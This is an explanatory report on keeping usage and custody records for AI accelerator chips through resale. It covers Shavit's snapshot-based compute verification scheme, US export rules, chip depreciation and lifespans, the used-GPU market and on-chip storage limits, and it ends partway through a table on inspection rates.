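# Keeping AI chip usage records from first use through resale to destruction

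## What are AI chip usage records, and why does resale make them hard to keep?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre processor for training and running artificial intelligence models, such as Nvidia's H100. Training a large model can take thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months, and the fast links between them distinguish them from the graphics cards in gaming computers. Governments and researchers have come to see the chips as a convenient means of overseeing AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that hardware is easier to detect, count and withhold than data, algorithms or finished models, which people can easily copy and share.

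An overseer who has counted the chips may still want to know what a particular chip did and who had it at the time. These questions call for separate records. A usage record is evidence of what a chip computed and when, while a custody record is evidence of who owned or controlled the chip, and where it was, at any given time.

One example of a usage record is the stored output of DCGM Exporter, a monitoring program from Nvidia. The program reads each chip's temperature, utilisation, memory use, power draw and error events, and publishes them with the chip's unique ID, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). Stored over time, these readings can show that a chip was busy throughout a particular night. A custody record, by contrast, could be a ledger entry that places the same chip in a named company's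 data centre from a given date.

Both kinds of record depend on features of the chip itself. The maker gives each chip a permanent serial number, which an inspector can often read both through software and on the physical part. The chip also runs firmware, the low-level software underneath the customer's programs. Makers can sign firmware cryptographically and build the hardware so that it starts only signed versions. Attestation builds on this by having the device produce a signed statement about its identity and the firmware it is running, which someone can check remotely. This provides evidence about the recording equipment, but a log is still needed to show what the chip has been computing.

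### Shavit's snapshot scheme

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave the first detailed design for such a log, and the design remains a proposal. It imagines an inspector checking whether a chip owner has followed a rule on training large models. The rule might cap the total computation that goes into a model, or forbid certain training data, such as code for attacking computer systems. Shavit assumes the owner would cheat, but only if it could still look compliant afterwards.

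The scheme relies on each chip's memory holding an up-to-date piece of a large model throughout training. The model's weights, the numbers it learns, do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them into shards and put one shard on each chip. Every training step updates every shard.

The firmware takes weight snapshots by briefly freezing the chip at random moments and copying that fragment. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load a fake set of weights just beforehand. Each snapshot goes to the host computer, and the owner keeps it in its own long-term storage, so the inspector does not take possession of a trade secret. The firmware also computes a hash of the snapshot, which is a short fingerprint. Nobody can rebuild the snapshot from its hash, but anyone who has the snapshot can check that the two match.

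Shavit describes two places to store the hash. The firmware can write it to permanent on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, which suits a data centre with no outside connection. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash with its private key, send it to a central server that the inspector trusts, and resume work only once the server acknowledges receipt.

Later the inspector asks the owner for the snapshot that matches the hash. In practice no other file will match, so the owner cannot substitute a more innocent one. A fragment of weights reveals little by itself, so the inspector also asks for the training transcript, which contains the run's settings (including its random seed), the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved during training. If the training described in the transcript produces the snapshot, the inspector knows what the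 chip was doing and can check whether the run followed the rule.

Checking a transcript is the hardest part. A full rerun would cost as much as the original training, and small hardware variations would make the two runs drift apart anyway. Shavit borrows from a technique called proof of learning, which other researchers developed so that a company could prove that it had trained a model. The inspector picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, $W_i$ and $W_{i+k}$, which lie $k$ training steps apart. Starting from $W_i$, the inspector reruns only those steps on the recorded data, obtains $W'_{i+k}$, and accepts the segment if the difference is small enough:

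$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert_2 < \epsilon$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for hardware noise. To protect secrets, the owner at first hands over only hashes of the transcript and opens the real files later, inside a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

It is unclear how well this would hold up. Researchers have published forgeries that pass the original proof-of-learning test, and Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger forger. This forger knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more than the training run cost to hide it. Shavit suggests that owners could commit to their settings and data at the start by having the firmware log a hash of them, before anyone knows which snapshots will follow. That would not work for some kinds of reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist in advance. He leaves a provably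 secure method to future work.

### Why somebody has to look at the chip

In principle, chips could send their logs remotely, so nobody would need to inspect them in person. Shavit does not think this is enough against a determined owner, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat both its attestation and its firmware checks. However, most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from a later examination.

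Inspectors check a random sample of chips, which is enough because they need to catch only one chip from each large training run. They either go to the data centre or have the servers sent to a neutral site. They compare each chip's serial number with the one they asked for, to confirm that it is the right chip and that the owner has not secretly sold it. They also read the hashes off the chip and look for signs that someone has tampered with the logging mechanism.

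The serial-number check works only if inspectors already know which chips the owner is supposed to have, so Shavit adds a directory of chip owners. His usage records therefore depend on custody records from the beginning.

He acknowledges other gaps in the scheme. He knows of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish AI training from other work the chips do, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt for now. Hundreds of thousands of chips had already shipped by 2023, many without the security features the scheme needs.

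### Who would want the records

Export enforcers have the most immediate interest, mostly in custody, because they want to know whether a chip has reached a prohibited buyer or country. Usage records could also matter to them. Shavit suggests that some restrictions might become unnecessary if the United States and China could agree on permitted uses for controlled chips and check them.

Domestic regulators need usage records to check what companies report to them. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and attaches extra duties to it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers supply, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

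Treaty verifiers would demand the most from usage records, because they would be checking on governments, which can use all the resources of a state to cheat. No such treaty exists, and Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would most need are also the least mature.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Data centres cannot currently buy firmware that logs computation for an inspector. Ansari rates on-chip metering, in which the hardware counts its own operations, as still requiring research and development, and cites earlier work that found no functional prototypes. He reports one estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

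Commercial telemetry is plentiful by comparison. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power. Cloud companies keep billing records of chip-hours and of which types of accelerator each customer used. Ansari considers these records usable for oversight today, although each provider's records cover only its own business and miss chips that companies run on their own premises. Classifiers using this sort of data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the training.

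Operators collect all this to run their machines. Ansari judges the existing counters the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner, because they were designed for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. Researchers at the security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers publishing readings from DCGM Exporter to the open internet without a password, Help Net Security reports, and a flaw in the program let outsiders crash it. A crash cuts off the readings, leaving a gap in the evidence an inspector would need. At Voltage Park, which rents out GPUs (the class of chip that includes the H100), customers had installed all of the exposed exporters. So even before any sale, a tenant rather than the chip's owner may hold the log.

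Nvidia has gone further in tracking custody of its chips. Its Fleet Intelligence service uses software that customers install to monitor their chips' health, integrity and inventory. In early November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the service was voluntary except for Southeast Asian companies seeking official partner status, and Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service, so that it could verify the chips' location and identity. Nvidia is imposing this requirement as a condition of business, and no statute mandates it. Nvidia says the service monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool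 To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

The law has also shifted, though mainly towards records about customers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November. It requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

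The agency expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its own customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These records identify who rented the computing power and who owns the renter, but they do not describe the computation. To show that it stayed under the threshold, a data centre will also need figures for how much capacity each restricted customer had, which amount to a coarse usage record.

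Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) interprets the rule to mean that a licence requirement can arise after the original export, if a data centre later starts serving restricted customers. On this reading, the requirement applies even if the current holder bought the chips second-hand and took no part in the first sale.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would add more tracking of who holds chips and where. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 House committee text, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as such a mechanism. According to the summary on Congress Docket, the Senate bill would let the department keep records of chips' locations and end-users.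 It would only have the department assess checks on what a chip is running, with the option to require them later. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that congressional leaders had cleared the measure for inclusion in the annual defence bill by early December, but Congress had still to pass it.

### What a sale does to the evidence

Shavit's inspector deals with one party, which owns the chip, trains the model and stores the files. Renting already splits the evidence, since the renter has the transcript and the owner has the chip. A sale spreads it further. The table tracks each piece of evidence through an ordinary sale in which only the hardware changes hands.

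| Evidence | Where the design puts it | Where it is after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Hash, if kept on the chip | Protected memory | With the buyer |
| Hash, if sent away | The inspector's trusted server | Still on the server |
| Snapshot contents | The owner's storage | With the seller, unless the seller deletes them |
| Training transcript | The storage of whoever trained the model | With the seller or a former tenant |
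| Knowledge of what the job was | The staff who ran it | With the seller's staff, or lost when they leave |

Suppose an inspector samples the chip a month after the sale and finds a hash from the month before the sale. The buyer has never seen the matching snapshot, so they cannot explain the hash. Shavit's scheme treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, but this buyer has not refused. The inspector also cannot assume that the hash came from a small, harmless job. Shavit notes that without a transcript, no one can tell whether a fragment of weights came from a large training run or a small one, so he wants owners to keep transcripts for both.

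The design requires owners to store transcripts until the inspector has checked them, but a dishonest owner could finish a forbidden run, sell the chips before the next inspection, and delete the transcripts. The buyers would then hold the hashes, and if the chips were sold in small lots to many buyers, the traces of a single run would be spread across many data centres. Resale also makes the physical examination harder to interpret, because an inspector who finds marks of tampering on a second-hand chip cannot tell from them which owner made them.

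Storing the hashes on a server preserves them if the chip is lost, but it does not show who should answer for them. A hash can be traced to a chip and a time. To identify the company that had the chip then, an inspector needs a custody record covering that time. The inspector also needs the company to still exist and to have kept its files.

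## How long does an AI chip stay in use, and how many hands does it pass through?

People who argue over how long AI chips last often confuse three lifetimes. Useful life is the number of years over which a company writes off the chip's cost in its accounts. Economic life lasts as long as the chip earns more than it costs to run. Physical life ends when the chip fails for good. Record keepers also need to know a fourth, service life, which runs from the chip's first use to its last under all its owners. Service life cannot be longer than physical life, and it usually ends sooner, when newer chips do the same work more cheaply.

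### What the accounts assume

Companies spread the price of a chip over its estimated useful life instead of reporting it all as an expense in the year they buy it. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses if the company assumes a four-year life and $5,000 a year if it assumes eight. The longer estimate raises reported profit even though the chip is the same.

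Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all assume that their servers last five to six years. Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, generally uses six years for servers and network equipment in its annual report for 2025. The filings in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* show that Amazon has revised its estimate three times since 2022. It raised the estimate for servers from four years to five in 2022, citing better hardware, software and data-centre design, and to six in 2024. In January 2025 it went back to five years for some equipment because AI technology was developing faster. This change added $1.4 billion to that year's depreciation. Amazon also decided in late 2024 to retire some equipment early, and took charges of about $920 million.

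Meta, by contrast, lengthened the estimated useful life of most of its servers to 5.5 years in the same month, which Hudson Labs reports cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion. *Neocloudové firmy oznámily delší životnost čipů pro AI*, in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, puts the usual estimate for GPUs rented out by neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius at about six years, up from about three before the AI boom.

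These categories are broad. They lump servers together with network equipment, and an AI chip is only one part of a server.

### Nvidia's case and Kshirsagar's reply

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks the depreciation schedules are too long. Rajgopal reports Burry's estimate that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

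Nvidia answers that when newer chips take over the training of large models, the older ones can be resold for inference (running a finished model to answer users) and later for general scientific computing. Buyers at each stage would support the price. Analysts at Alpine, quoted in Fortune (2025), argued similarly that inference often does not need the latest hardware, so a company can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

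In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, accepts the logic of this "value cascade" and agrees that it could justify five or six years even if a chip is competitive at the frontier for only one or two. But he doubts that enough buyers exist. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had passed $115 billion a year, the market for older chips was a fraction of that, and most businesses rent inference from the big clouds. A buyer of used H100s also needs power, cooling and expertise, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies as the likely sellers.

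He also expects new supply to arrive too quickly. Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year, and each does more computing per watt than the last. A data centre with no spare electricity may therefore earn more by replacing a working H100 than by keeping it.

Kshirsagar based his argument on rental prices. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour at the peak but only $2.10 by 17 December 2025, when an A100, the previous generation, cost $1.35. He took these prices to be barely above running costs and concluded that old chips would find buyers, but at prices too low to support a five- or six-year depreciation schedule.

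### What happened to prices in 2026

Rents have since risen. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and recovered to $2.35 by March. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 transactions was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). H100 rents were still rising in the last week of November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

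Reports disagree about how much H100 rents have risen since January. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures from a price tracker, Ornn Data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives the increase as 35%, but the Russian site ixbt.com gives 54% in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). One of them may have misread the source. Ixbt.com presents a range of 9% to 143% as price rises since January, whereas Asianet Newsable describes the same range as the gap between actual rents and a steady six-year decline. Both say that A100 rents rose too. Ixbt.com adds that H100 rents fell about 23% below their January level in the first quarter before recovering, so the measured change depends a good deal on the month.

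The A100, the longest-running case, rented for $4.10 an hour on Amazon's cloud in 2020, and Zeoli finds it renting for $1.02 to $1.58 six years later. He puts the cash cost of running one at about $0.40 an hour. By that estimate, even Kshirsagar's figure of $1.35 was more than three times the running cost. But the $0.40 covers only electricity and data-centre space, so staff, repairs and unrented hours would narrow the margin.

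In August 2026 CoreWeave said it had signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029, which Hospodářské noviny takes as evidence of a nine-year life. The A100 design will be nine years old by then, but the chips in the contract may be younger, since Nvidia kept selling A100s after 2020.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October that GPUs can serve for eight years or more instead of the four that people used to assume, according to ixbt.com's *Nvidia* (2026). Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg said the same month that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier and that Meta would probably keep using its chips after writing them off. Huang sells the chips and Zuckerberg has spent heavily on them, so neither is neutral, but the rental figures support the general direction of their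 claims.

Resale prices are harder to establish because sellers usually publish asking prices rather than sale prices. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), an article by the reseller Standard Mobile Company, puts used A100s at $2,800 to $4,500 in April 2026, compared with $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023. That is a loss of 55% to 81% in three years, less than the 85% to 90% within three to four years that the financial analyst Gil Luria had warned of in an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

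Other figures are much higher. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of a trading platform, shows $9,490 for an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and $25,860 for an H100, though the page labels these prices illustrative. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 during the mid-2024 shortage, above the price of new ones, and then fell sharply in price.

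Kshirsagar's rental evidence is therefore out of date, and his doubt about the number of buyers now looks weaker. His point about new supply has not been properly tested, because demand for computing power exceeded supply for much of 2026. Old chips could still quickly become uneconomic if the newest ones become plentiful. Higher rental prices do not settle the accounting dispute either. Rajgopal notes that the used-chip market is thin, that shortages and gluts distort its prices, and that an old chip still working does not prove the company spread its cost correctly.

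Both outcomes make records harder to keep. If Nvidia is right, chips will work for eight years or longer, and some will pass through several owners as they move down the cascade. If Kshirsagar is right, first owners will want to get rid of their chips early.

Zeoli's estimate of an H100's earnings suggests that the first owner has a lot of freedom over when to sell. He assumes that the chip cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, and is rented out 70% of the time. It nets $32,500 in the first year, $17,800 in the second, and about $12,000 a year by the fourth. The owner recovers the price during the second year and can then keep the chip, lease it, or sell it when a good offer comes. A buyer who paid the same price in 2025, after rents had fallen, would take longer to recover it.

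### How often chips fail

Some of the pessimism about chip lifetimes comes from a claim that chips wear out quickly. Kshirsagar's post for Princeton CITP, *Lifespan of AI Chips*, cites an unnamed Google architect who thought GPUs under normal AI workloads would survive one to two years, or three at most. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* reports that Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, has said the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, are still running at 100% utilisation. Vahdat was speaking on the record about his own company's chips, but his experience with TPUs may not apply to GPUs.

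Zeoli collects measurements from several large clusters:

| Cluster | Chips | Period | What the operators counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, training Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 54 days | 148 stoppages from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory |
| NCSA Delta (US supercomputer) | 448 A100s | 895 days | 0.36% of cards replaced per year |
| NCSA Delta | 608 H100s | 146 days | 0.82% of cards replaced per year |
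| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 27,756 V100s | 5.5 years | 0.4% ever had a double-bit memory error |

People often turn Meta's figures into a failure rate of 9% a year. The calculation is

$$\frac{148+72}{16{,}384}\times\frac{365}{54}\approx 9\%$$

But Meta counted interruptions to the job, and most memory errors need only a restart, after which the chip stops using the faulty part of its memory. The Delta figures count cards that staff physically replaced, which is closer to measuring when a chip's life ends, but they include only six replacements. The rates imply that only two of those were H100s, so the true H100 rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The Oak Ridge figure comes from a far bigger fleet over a longer time, but covers only one kind of fault.

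Failure rates may also climb as chips age, especially where cooling is poor. In an older GPU fleet that the blogger Sean Goedecke examined, more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled section survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90% in that section's lowest positions but somewhat over 60% in its highest.

Most chips should be physically able to outlast a six-year schedule if their owners keep them cool. But even a low failure rate matters for custody records, because each replacement removes one serial number from the building and brings in another. At a failure rate of 0.82% a year, the operator of a cluster the size of Meta's would replace about 134 cards annually.

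### How old the chips in service are

Cloud companies' retirement dates give some idea of how long chips remain commercially useful. Zeoli reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and that Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight years. Both companies had dropped the older K80 after about seven. None of these chips had stopped working. As with the CoreWeave contract, these ages are measured from the design's launch, so they are upper limits for individual chips.

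A chip can also stay in use after a big cloud provider retires it. The V100 is nearly ten years old, and ixbt.com reports that people still buy it to run medium-sized language models.

Chips train leading models for much less time than they stay in use. For nine chip designs from the V100 onwards, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, measured the time from each design's release to the publication of the last notable model trained on it. The median was 2.1 years, and the range was 0.3 to 6.5 years. The usage records most useful to an inspector of large training runs will therefore tend to date from early in a chip's life, often before its first resale.

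Most of these resales have not happened yet. Zeoli calculates that if the number of installed chips grows by 50% a year, 61% of them are two years old or younger.

### Who has a hand in one chip

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google.

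A technology company may own chips jointly with a data-centre developer and outside investors, through a joint venture or a company set up solely for that purpose. The chips may also be collateral for a loan. Zeoli finds that lenders expect such loans to be repaid over three to five years, faster than owners write off the chips in their accounts.

| Party | What it controls | Usage data it produces |
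|---|---|---|
| Legal owner, sometimes a leasing company or joint venture | The right to sell the chip | None, unless it also runs the chip |
| Lender | A claim on the chip if the borrower defaults | None |
| Data-centre landlord | The building, power and cooling | Electricity readings for a room or rack |
| Cloud operator | The servers, and who may use them | Billing records and chip telemetry |
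| Cloud tenant | The jobs | Job logs, training data, checkpoints and sometimes telemetry |

One company can fill several of these roles. Google owns data centres and chips, runs a cloud, and trains its own models. The roles could also be split among several companies. For example, an investment vehicle could own a chip that a neocloud operates in a rented building, and Microsoft might rent that capacity and resell it to an AI lab. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft resells neocloud capacity to its customers, and ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* lists CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda, Iren and Nebius among the neoclouds Microsoft has agreements with.

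In that example, the vehicle, the neocloud, the landlord, Microsoft and the lab are all involved with the chip before anyone resells it, and a lender could be a sixth party.

Nvidia's sales figures do not always show even who will first install its chips, because its immediate customer may be a firm that assembles servers. Epoch AI estimates aggregate chip ownership by owner, chip type and period, and has a separate dataset on chip use (*AI Chip Users Documentation*). Neither dataset follows individual chips, so they cannot show how many owners a typical chip has had.

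### What counts as a change of control

A sale is the simplest transfer. In a trade-in, the owner gives old chips to a supplier as part payment for new ones, and the supplier holds them until it finds another buyer. When a lease ends, the chips return to a leasing company that may never have run a job on them, while the former lessee keeps the usage records. In October 2026 a provider in east China was quoting five-year leases for 128 H100 servers, according to SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. If the servers date from 2023, they will be about eight years old when the lease ends.

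Control can also change while the chip stays in its rack. A merger puts every chip a company owns under new control at once, as when SpaceX acquired xAI. If a borrower defaults, the lender may repossess the chips and bring in another operator without moving them. In an insolvency, an administrator takes charge of a company's hardware and records, and may sell the hardware while nobody pays to store the records. A registry that relied on shipping documents would not record any of these events.

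Neocloud debt makes repossession and insolvency worth planning for. Asianet Newsable reported that shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell hard in October 2026 as investors questioned whether data-centre operators with large debts could earn enough. Elon Musk said SpaceX had borrowed $40 billion to buy GPUs and expand its data centres.

The cloud customers who rent a chip change much more often than its owners, sometimes within hours, and the cloud operator's billing records can show who was renting it at a given time.

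### The lawful market in used chips

Resellers, brokers and online marketplaces trade used AI chips openly. Compute Exchange (2026) opened a marketplace for used and refurbished GPUs in July, mainly for H100s and A100s. Buyers submit a request, and the company matches them with suppliers and helps with shipping. The company says requests have ranged from hundreds of GPUs to tens of thousands. It also offers independent hardware tests before a deal closes. Buyers can learn a chip's condition from these tests, but not what it computed for its previous owner.

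Stoa's platform handles trades from the first request for a quote to settlement, and the company says it keeps a record of every step. These records could help a regulator trace custody, but they would cover only trades on that platform, and no general rule requires Stoa to send them to a chip registry.

Some chips are offered on less specialised marketplaces, such as eBay. In October 2026 a reseller, Core 4 Solutions, listed a decommissioned supercomputer with 9,600 A100s in 300 racks there for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. Tom's Hardware valued the A100s alone at about $24 million, or $2,500 each. The listing later ended with no confirmed sale, according to Mint's *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay*. An outsider cannot tell from such a listing whether the reseller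 sold the machine whole, sold it in parts to several buyers, or kept it in the warehouse.

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for the size of this market. Standard Mobile Company estimates that AI upgrades displaced $4.2 billion worth of GPUs in 2025 and 2026, but it trades in this hardware and doesn't clearly explain its method. It is also hard to infer the number of chips from a dollar total, since $4.2 billion would buy between 930,000 and 1.5 million chips at the company's own A100 prices but about 160,000 at Stoa's illustrative H100 price. The company also says that large operators are discarding clusters barely two years old, which is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's plan to keep using old chips and CoreWeave's success in renting them out. Private deals and smuggled chips would add to any total.

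### Why a depreciation schedule is a poor clock for records

A chip can stay in use after its depreciation schedule ends, so the schedule is a poor basis for deciding how long to keep usage records. A lawmaker might choose it anyway because it already exists, auditors look at it, and it seems to show how long the chip will last. Suppose a law required the owner to keep a chip's usage records until it had written off the chip's full cost. A company puts an H100 into service in January 2024 on a six-year schedule and sells it in January 2028, and the buyer runs it until 2033. The company's original schedule would have ended in January 2030, while the chip was still in use.

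The first difficulty arises when the chip is sold in 2028. It leaves the seller's books, and the seller could argue that its record-keeping duty ends there. The buyer starts a new depreciation schedule based on the second-hand price, perhaps over three years. That schedule ends in 2031, while the chip is still in use.

Keeping the original end date of January 2030 would not help much. Records of a job from February 2024 would last almost six years, but records of a job from December 2029 would last about a month. Nothing would cover the three years of use after the end date.

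Owners could also partly control how long they must keep records. Identical chips would have different deadlines at Alphabet and Meta, and a change like Amazon's in 2025 would shorten the retention period by a year for reasons unrelated to oversight. Auditors check whether an estimate is reasonable for financial reporting, not how long an inspector might need the evidence.

The rule would also miss many of the companies with the most informative records. An AI lab that trains its model on rented chips has no depreciation schedule for them, because they are on another company's balance sheet.

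## Can the records travel inside the chip?

Usage records stored on a chip would go with it through every sale, lease and repossession, however long it was used. An inspector could read the chip's history even if an earlier owner had gone bankrupt or thrown its files away. Whether this can work depends largely on how much a chip can store and who can erase it.

Makers can already burn a private key into a chip during manufacture, which the chip then uses to sign its attestations. The H100 has such a key. The key stays the same when the chip is sold, so an inspector can tell that attestations signed under two different owners came from the same chip.

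### What Nvidia's chips retain

The manual for nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line tool for managing GPUs, describes which data the chips keep and which data an owner can reset. Some of the data is stored in the InfoROM, a small memory on the GPU's circuit board that keeps its contents when the power is off.

| Data | What it shows | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number and unique ID | Which board and which GPU this is | Neither ever changes |
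| Lifetime memory-error counts | Errors over the GPU's whole life | The tool cannot clear them on the A100 generation or later |
| Memory repairs | Faulty rows of memory that the GPU has replaced with spares | They last for the GPU's life |
| Running time | Total time with Nvidia's driver loaded | It accumulates, and the manual lists no command for resetting it |
| Recent error counts | Errors since the driver last loaded | They restart whenever the driver loads |
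| Per-process accounting | Resources that each program used | An administrator can clear it or switch it off |

Several GPUs on one board may share a serial number. The unique ID distinguishes them, but only the serial number appears on the board's label, so a chip registry would need both.

On GPUs older than the A100, including the V100, which people still buy second-hand, an administrator can wipe the lifetime error counts with one command. Records of memory repairs are harder to lose. Nvidia's *Row Remapping* gives a limit of 512 repairs per GPU. According to Nvidia's *User Visible Statistics*, the repair count shown to users is the number of entries in the InfoROM, so it is only as reliable as that memory.

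The running-time total works like a car's odometer. Version 595 of Nvidia's monitoring library added a function for reading it, according to the library's *Change Log*. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* defines the total as the cumulative number of seconds the GPU has had the driver loaded, so it includes idle time. On Linux, the driver unloads when no program is using the GPU, unless the operator has chosen to keep it loaded, so two chips that did the same work can show different totals.

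The total becomes more useful if someone records it at each sale. Suppose a chip shows 20,000 hours when its first owner sells it and 31,000 when the second owner sells it 18 months later. The second owner added 11,000 hours. A reading below 20,000 at the second sale would point to tampering or a fault. No one could tell from these readings what the chip computed.

Per-process accounting comes closest to a usage log. When an administrator switches it on, it keeps statistics on each program that runs on the GPU. It has space for a limited number of programs and overwrites the oldest when full, and an owner could clear it to hide past use.

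Records can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with them, so an inspector who treated every strange reading as fraud would accuse some honest owners. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes H100s that reported 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 corrected memory errors, the largest number that 64 bits can hold. Dell attributes this to a miscalculation and recommends a driver update. Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle the infoROM Error?* says that if the InfoROM fails its health check, the driver will treat its contents as unreliable, and the stored error records may be affected.

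These readings help with maintenance and with telling a used chip from a new one, but they do not identify the model a chip was training. The chip would need a separate log for that.

### How much space a log would need

Shavit's snapshot scheme provides a way to estimate the size. His worked figures assume that each chip takes 0.1 snapshots a day, or one every ten days on average. Over six years of continuous service that comes to

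$$0.1 \times 365 \times 6 = 219 \text{ snapshots}$$

The chip can hold the hashes but not the snapshots themselves. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so all 219 would take up about 7 kilobytes. Each snapshot could be as large as the chip's memory, which is 80 gigabytes on a standard H100. At that size, 219 snapshots would take up about 17.5 terabytes, or 2.5 billion times as much as the hashes.

The log would need spare room because snapshots happen at random. Some chips would take more than 219, but almost none would take more than 300. With the time of each snapshot added, 300 entries would take up about 12 kilobytes. Nvidia's boards already keep a list of up to 512 memory repairs, so a list of this length is not unusual, although the snapshot entries would need much stronger protection.

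The 17.5 terabytes is an upper limit, because weights share the chip's memory with working data and Shavit's firmware copies only the weights. A chip that ran one finished model for users all year would also hold the same weights throughout, so the owner could keep a single copy to match all of that year's hashes.

This saving isn't possible for training, because the weights change at every step. The owner also can't delete a snapshot and recreate it later from the training transcript, because a rerun would not be exact enough to match the hash. For an owner with 100,000 chips, six years of hashes would fit in 0.7 gigabytes, while the snapshots could reach 1.75 million terabytes.

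A chip with very little protected memory could store a single running fingerprint instead of the whole list. Each time it took a snapshot, it would combine the old fingerprint $c_{i-1}$ with the new snapshot's hash $h_i$ and the time $t_i$, and hash the result:

$$c_i = \mathcal{H}(c_{i-1} \,\Vert\, h_i \,\Vert\, t_i)$$

The latest value is always 32 bytes long. Someone would keep the full list outside the chip, and an inspector could recompute the chain to check that nobody had removed or altered an entry. If the list were lost, the value would prove only that records had once existed.

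A meter would need even less space. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Petrie to scatter small security blocks across a chip. Each block would hold a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

A count of a chip's operations takes very little storage. At the $10^{15}$ operations per second that Shavit assumes for an H100, six years of non-stop work comes to about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations, a number that fits in ten bytes. But the total does not distinguish one forbidden training run from thousands of small jobs, and it distinguishes one owner's work from the next owner's only if someone reads it at the sale.

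### Why most chips would be sold unread

Storing the hashes on the chip would matter less if inspectors read every chip regularly. Shavit's scheme works because they do not have to. His table gives the number of chips they would need to examine each year to have a 90% chance of catching a large training run within 30 days of its end. These are the figures for an owner with 100,000 H100s:

| Operations in the training run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections a year | Share of the owner's chips |
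|---|---|---|---|
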